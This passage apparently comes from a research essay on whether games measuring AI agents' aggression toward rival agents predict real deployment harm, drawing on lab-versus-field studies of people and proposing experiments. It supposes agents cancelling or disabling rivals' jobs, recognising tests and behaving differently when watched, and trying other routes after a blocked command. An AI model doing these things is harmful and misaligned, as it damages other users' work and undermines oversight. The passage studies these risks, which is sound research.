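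An operator with a credible warning of damage can't simply wait to see whether it happens. It could limit the study to jobs that are easy to restart and agree beforehand to step in after a set number of attacks. Stepping in would prevent researchers from measuring how far a conflict escalates, but they could still count the first attacks.

### One model in three settings

Researchers could also put one version of a model in a text game, a simulation with realistic tools and records, and live work, while keeping its instructions and incentives as similar as possible. If the model attacks in the game but not in the simulation, the task or the tools probably matter. If it stops attacking only in live work, the likelier causes are real stakes, human oversight or evaluation awareness. Some differences between the settings will remain. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests built on social games, acknowledges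 that real interactions often last longer and have a richer context and looser rules.

Economists have made this kind of comparison with people. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers then chose the quality of card to hand over. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers it was an experiment. There, a higher price hardly improved the quality unless the buyer could have the card checked and might come back.

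Levitt and List suggest that people behave better in a laboratory partly because they know researchers are watching and partly because of the choices they are given. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, and many give a substantial amount. When researchers also let players take money from the other person, the players gave little. This supports the objection that Gathering's results depended on the actions its designers supplied, although in the dictator game the missing option made people look kinder rather than more hostile.

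Such tests should be easier with AI models in some ways. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of the game, and researchers can start thousands of copies from the same state. Copies also can't decline to take part, as some card dealers did when invited to the laboratory. Those dealers seemed less generous at the show than the ones who accepted, though the samples were too small to be sure.

In other ways, models are harder to test than people. People change slowly, but a developer may replace a model between the game and the live test. When Saponara and colleagues ran a centipede game, two versions of GPT-5 released less than six months apart played very differently. Researchers would have to use the same version throughout, and their results might not apply to its successor. A model may also recognise the game as a test, whereas the dealers at the card show had little reason to suspect one.

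Comparing how the same model behaves with and without a rival in its way would help separate aggression from carelessness. An agent that cancels other firms' jobs just as often when it gains nothing is probably careless.

Researchers can't let a model harm outsiders to complete the comparison, but they could count its attempts by using a control program that records and blocks each harmful command. The first attempt would be the most informative, because an agent whose command fails may suspect a test or try something else.

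If a model attacked rivals at 20% of opportunities in the game and the simulation but almost never in live work with the same incentives and powers, that would be evidence against the claim that its disposition carries over. If it attacked at similar rates in all three settings, even when the resource was plentiful, the result would be hard to explain on either the sceptics' view or the middle view.

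### Changing the conditions at random

A live experiment could show whether scarcity causes attacks. Each day, the operator of the computing pool could reduce capacity for a randomly chosen half of the queues and compare attacks between the two halves. The operator could also stop randomly chosen agents from cancelling other firms' jobs and see whether those agents found other ways to obstruct the jobs. Random assignment would avoid the main problem with the German petrol data, which was that stations chose when to adopt pricing software.

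Such an experiment needs many observations. If scarcity raises the share of opportunities that lead to an attack from 1% to 2%, the operator would need about 2,300 independent opportunities in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If scarcity increased attacks on rivals but not damage to the agents' own jobs, sceptics could no longer call the attacks accidents. If scarcity had no effect in a large trial on a system that closely resembled Gathering, that would count against both the forecast and the middle view. Unless the experiment included a matching game, it would show only how scarcity affects deployed agents, not whether a game could have predicted the effect.

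Research on people gives some reason to expect the direction of an effect to carry over. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2014) reanalysed social science experiments run in parallel in the lab and the field. It found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results, but warned that the way researchers choose such comparisons may distort this figure.

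*Do great results in the lab hold up in the field?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a broader check by the psychologist Greg Mitchell, who collected 217 comparisons of lab and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The British Psychological Society reports that the lab and field effects had an overall correlation of about 0.7, but only 0.53 in social psychology, which is probably the area closest to conflict between agents. In 14% of the comparisons, the two effects ran in opposite directions. If games for AI agents were about as reliable, an operator could use one to choose which change to try first but would still have to test that change on its own system.

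This experiment faces tighter ethical limits because it deliberately makes conditions worse for some customers. Customers would have to agree beforehand, and removing the power to disable rivals is easier to justify than granting it. Authorities would probably be more reluctant to allow a test on public roads of whether cars obstruct each other than they were to allow the CIRCLES experiment, whose controllers were designed to help other drivers.

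### Ranking models by their scores

Researchers could measure predictive validity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of models by aggression in a game with their order by harm to other agents in deployment:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. With ten models, unrelated rankings produce a correlation above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 only 5% of the time. For a correlation of at least 0.65, the squared differences must add up to no more than 58, compared with an average of 165 for unrelated rankings.

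A study of ten models could easily fail to detect that a test is useful. If the true correlation were 0.5, the result would fall short of statistical significance about seven times in ten. Ten models may also provide less information than ten people, because models from the same developer share much of their training.

Evidence from people suggests that the correlation could be much lower than 0.5. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared people's choices in games with their conduct outside the laboratory. The working-paper version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), describes how 363 people visited a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the second day they played seven games for real money, choosing whether to share it, trust a partner or contribute to a group fund. On the third day they did an unrelated task, and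 as they left, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five favours: help with carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to one of three causes.

Only one of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside them was significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce two or three. Most of the correlations between choices in different games were significant, however. Saponara and colleagues also found that models mostly played consistently, though across two versions of a single game. A model may therefore play consistently even across several games without its choices predicting its behaviour outside them.

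The experiment can't rule out a weak connection. Each person received only one of the five requests, so each request had between 44 and 73 usable participants. With 50 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.28 to be significant. The 2019 version added a review of earlier research, in which 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. If the correlation for AI models were that low, researchers would need about 400 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

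Games can predict behavior better when they resemble the situation of interest. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tested how well four versions of the dictator game predicted donations to a charity collector on a university square. In the standard game, where players shared money with another student, the correlation was 0.21. Replacing the student with a charity didn't raise it. The correlation rose to about 0.58 when players also had to earn the money first, and to 0.65 when they had to hand their donation to a collector in person.

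By then, the game closely resembled the request on the square. The changes also didn't help predict whether the same people would show interest in volunteering. This supports the middle view's emphasis on matching the conditions, and suggests that developers would need a separate game for each kind of deployment instead of one general score for aggression.

Researchers have begun to compare models' rankings across tests. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ranked ten language models on 22 games, and the model that came last overall came first in three of them. The study also compared the rankings with six outside tests of knowledge, understanding of other people's beliefs, and privacy. For simple strategic games and economic games, none of the 12 correlations reached 0.65. The rankings reflect how often models won, which is different from how often they harmed each other.

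Patel and colleagues compare agents' public rankings in a competition with their results on hidden tests. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 entries in planning and −0.13 for 13 entries in carrying out tasks, with a plausible range of −0.64 to 0.45 for the second figure. Neither study followed the models into deployment. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a model's score in a social dilemma predicts how much it harms other agents in real use.

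In such a study, firms would need to assign similar work to each model at random. Otherwise, a model that customers chose for competitive work would look more aggressive than one that mostly answered emails. If a model has already scored badly, the firms should not give it harmful powers just to complete the ranking.

If aggression in the game correlated strongly with harm in deployment, and predicted that harm better than a ranking by general ability did, that would be evidence against the sceptics. A large study that found almost no correlation would be a reason not to use the game to choose between models. The middle view could still be right, because every model might become more aggressive when resources ran short.

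### When only the totals match

Agents might behave differently in a game and a deployment even if their average rate of attacks were the same. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a similar problem when they compared language models with people. Nine open models played a repeated game that hundreds of people had played earlier, in which each player interacted with several neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a lone defector earned 10, and players earned 0 otherwise.

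The researchers focused on Llama 4, whose average cooperation was the closest to people's of the nine models. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the model's agents in 29.1%. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The match is rough, and it is partly a result of choosing the closest model.

Individual behaviour differed much more. People varied more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among the agents. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. After an agent on the grid had defected, more cooperation around it had the opposite effect on its next move from the effect seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved some of the comparisons but did not correct these responses.

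The same could happen with attacks on rivals. Suppose agents cancel rivals' jobs at 2% of opportunities in both a game and a deployment. In the game, every agent might do so 2% of the time, while in the deployment one agent in 50 does so at every opportunity and the rest never do. Removing that agent would end the attacks in the deployment, but removing any one agent from the game would barely reduce them. Investigators should therefore also compare how much agents differ and how each responds to scarcity or to an earlier attack. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a matching total may be enough for a limited forecast under similar conditions, but not for predicting how individuals will respond to a change.

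### Counting incidents

Public reports of agents attacking each other will probably accumulate first, but they are the weakest evidence. They seldom include how many opportunities the agents had to attack. If reported attacks rose from 12 one year to 30 the next while opportunities grew fivefold, the number of reported attacks per opportunity would have halved. Companies may also keep attacks quiet or fail to notice them, and news of one case may prompt other companies to report theirs. A public register of attacks would need to protect customers' identities and commercial secrets, or few companies would contribute.

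It would help to compare these systems with similar ones that have no competing agents, because software also fails without competition. If jobs disappeared just as often in both, competition would be a poor explanation.

Incident reports are more useful when investigators can reconstruct what happened. One well-documented case of an agent deliberately disabling a rival, while operating under ordinary instructions and working oversight, would refute the claim that deployed agents never do this, but it would not show that the game predicted the attack or that scarcity caused it. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret. It might mean that agents are peaceful, that few can disable a rival, or that nobody is checking the logs.
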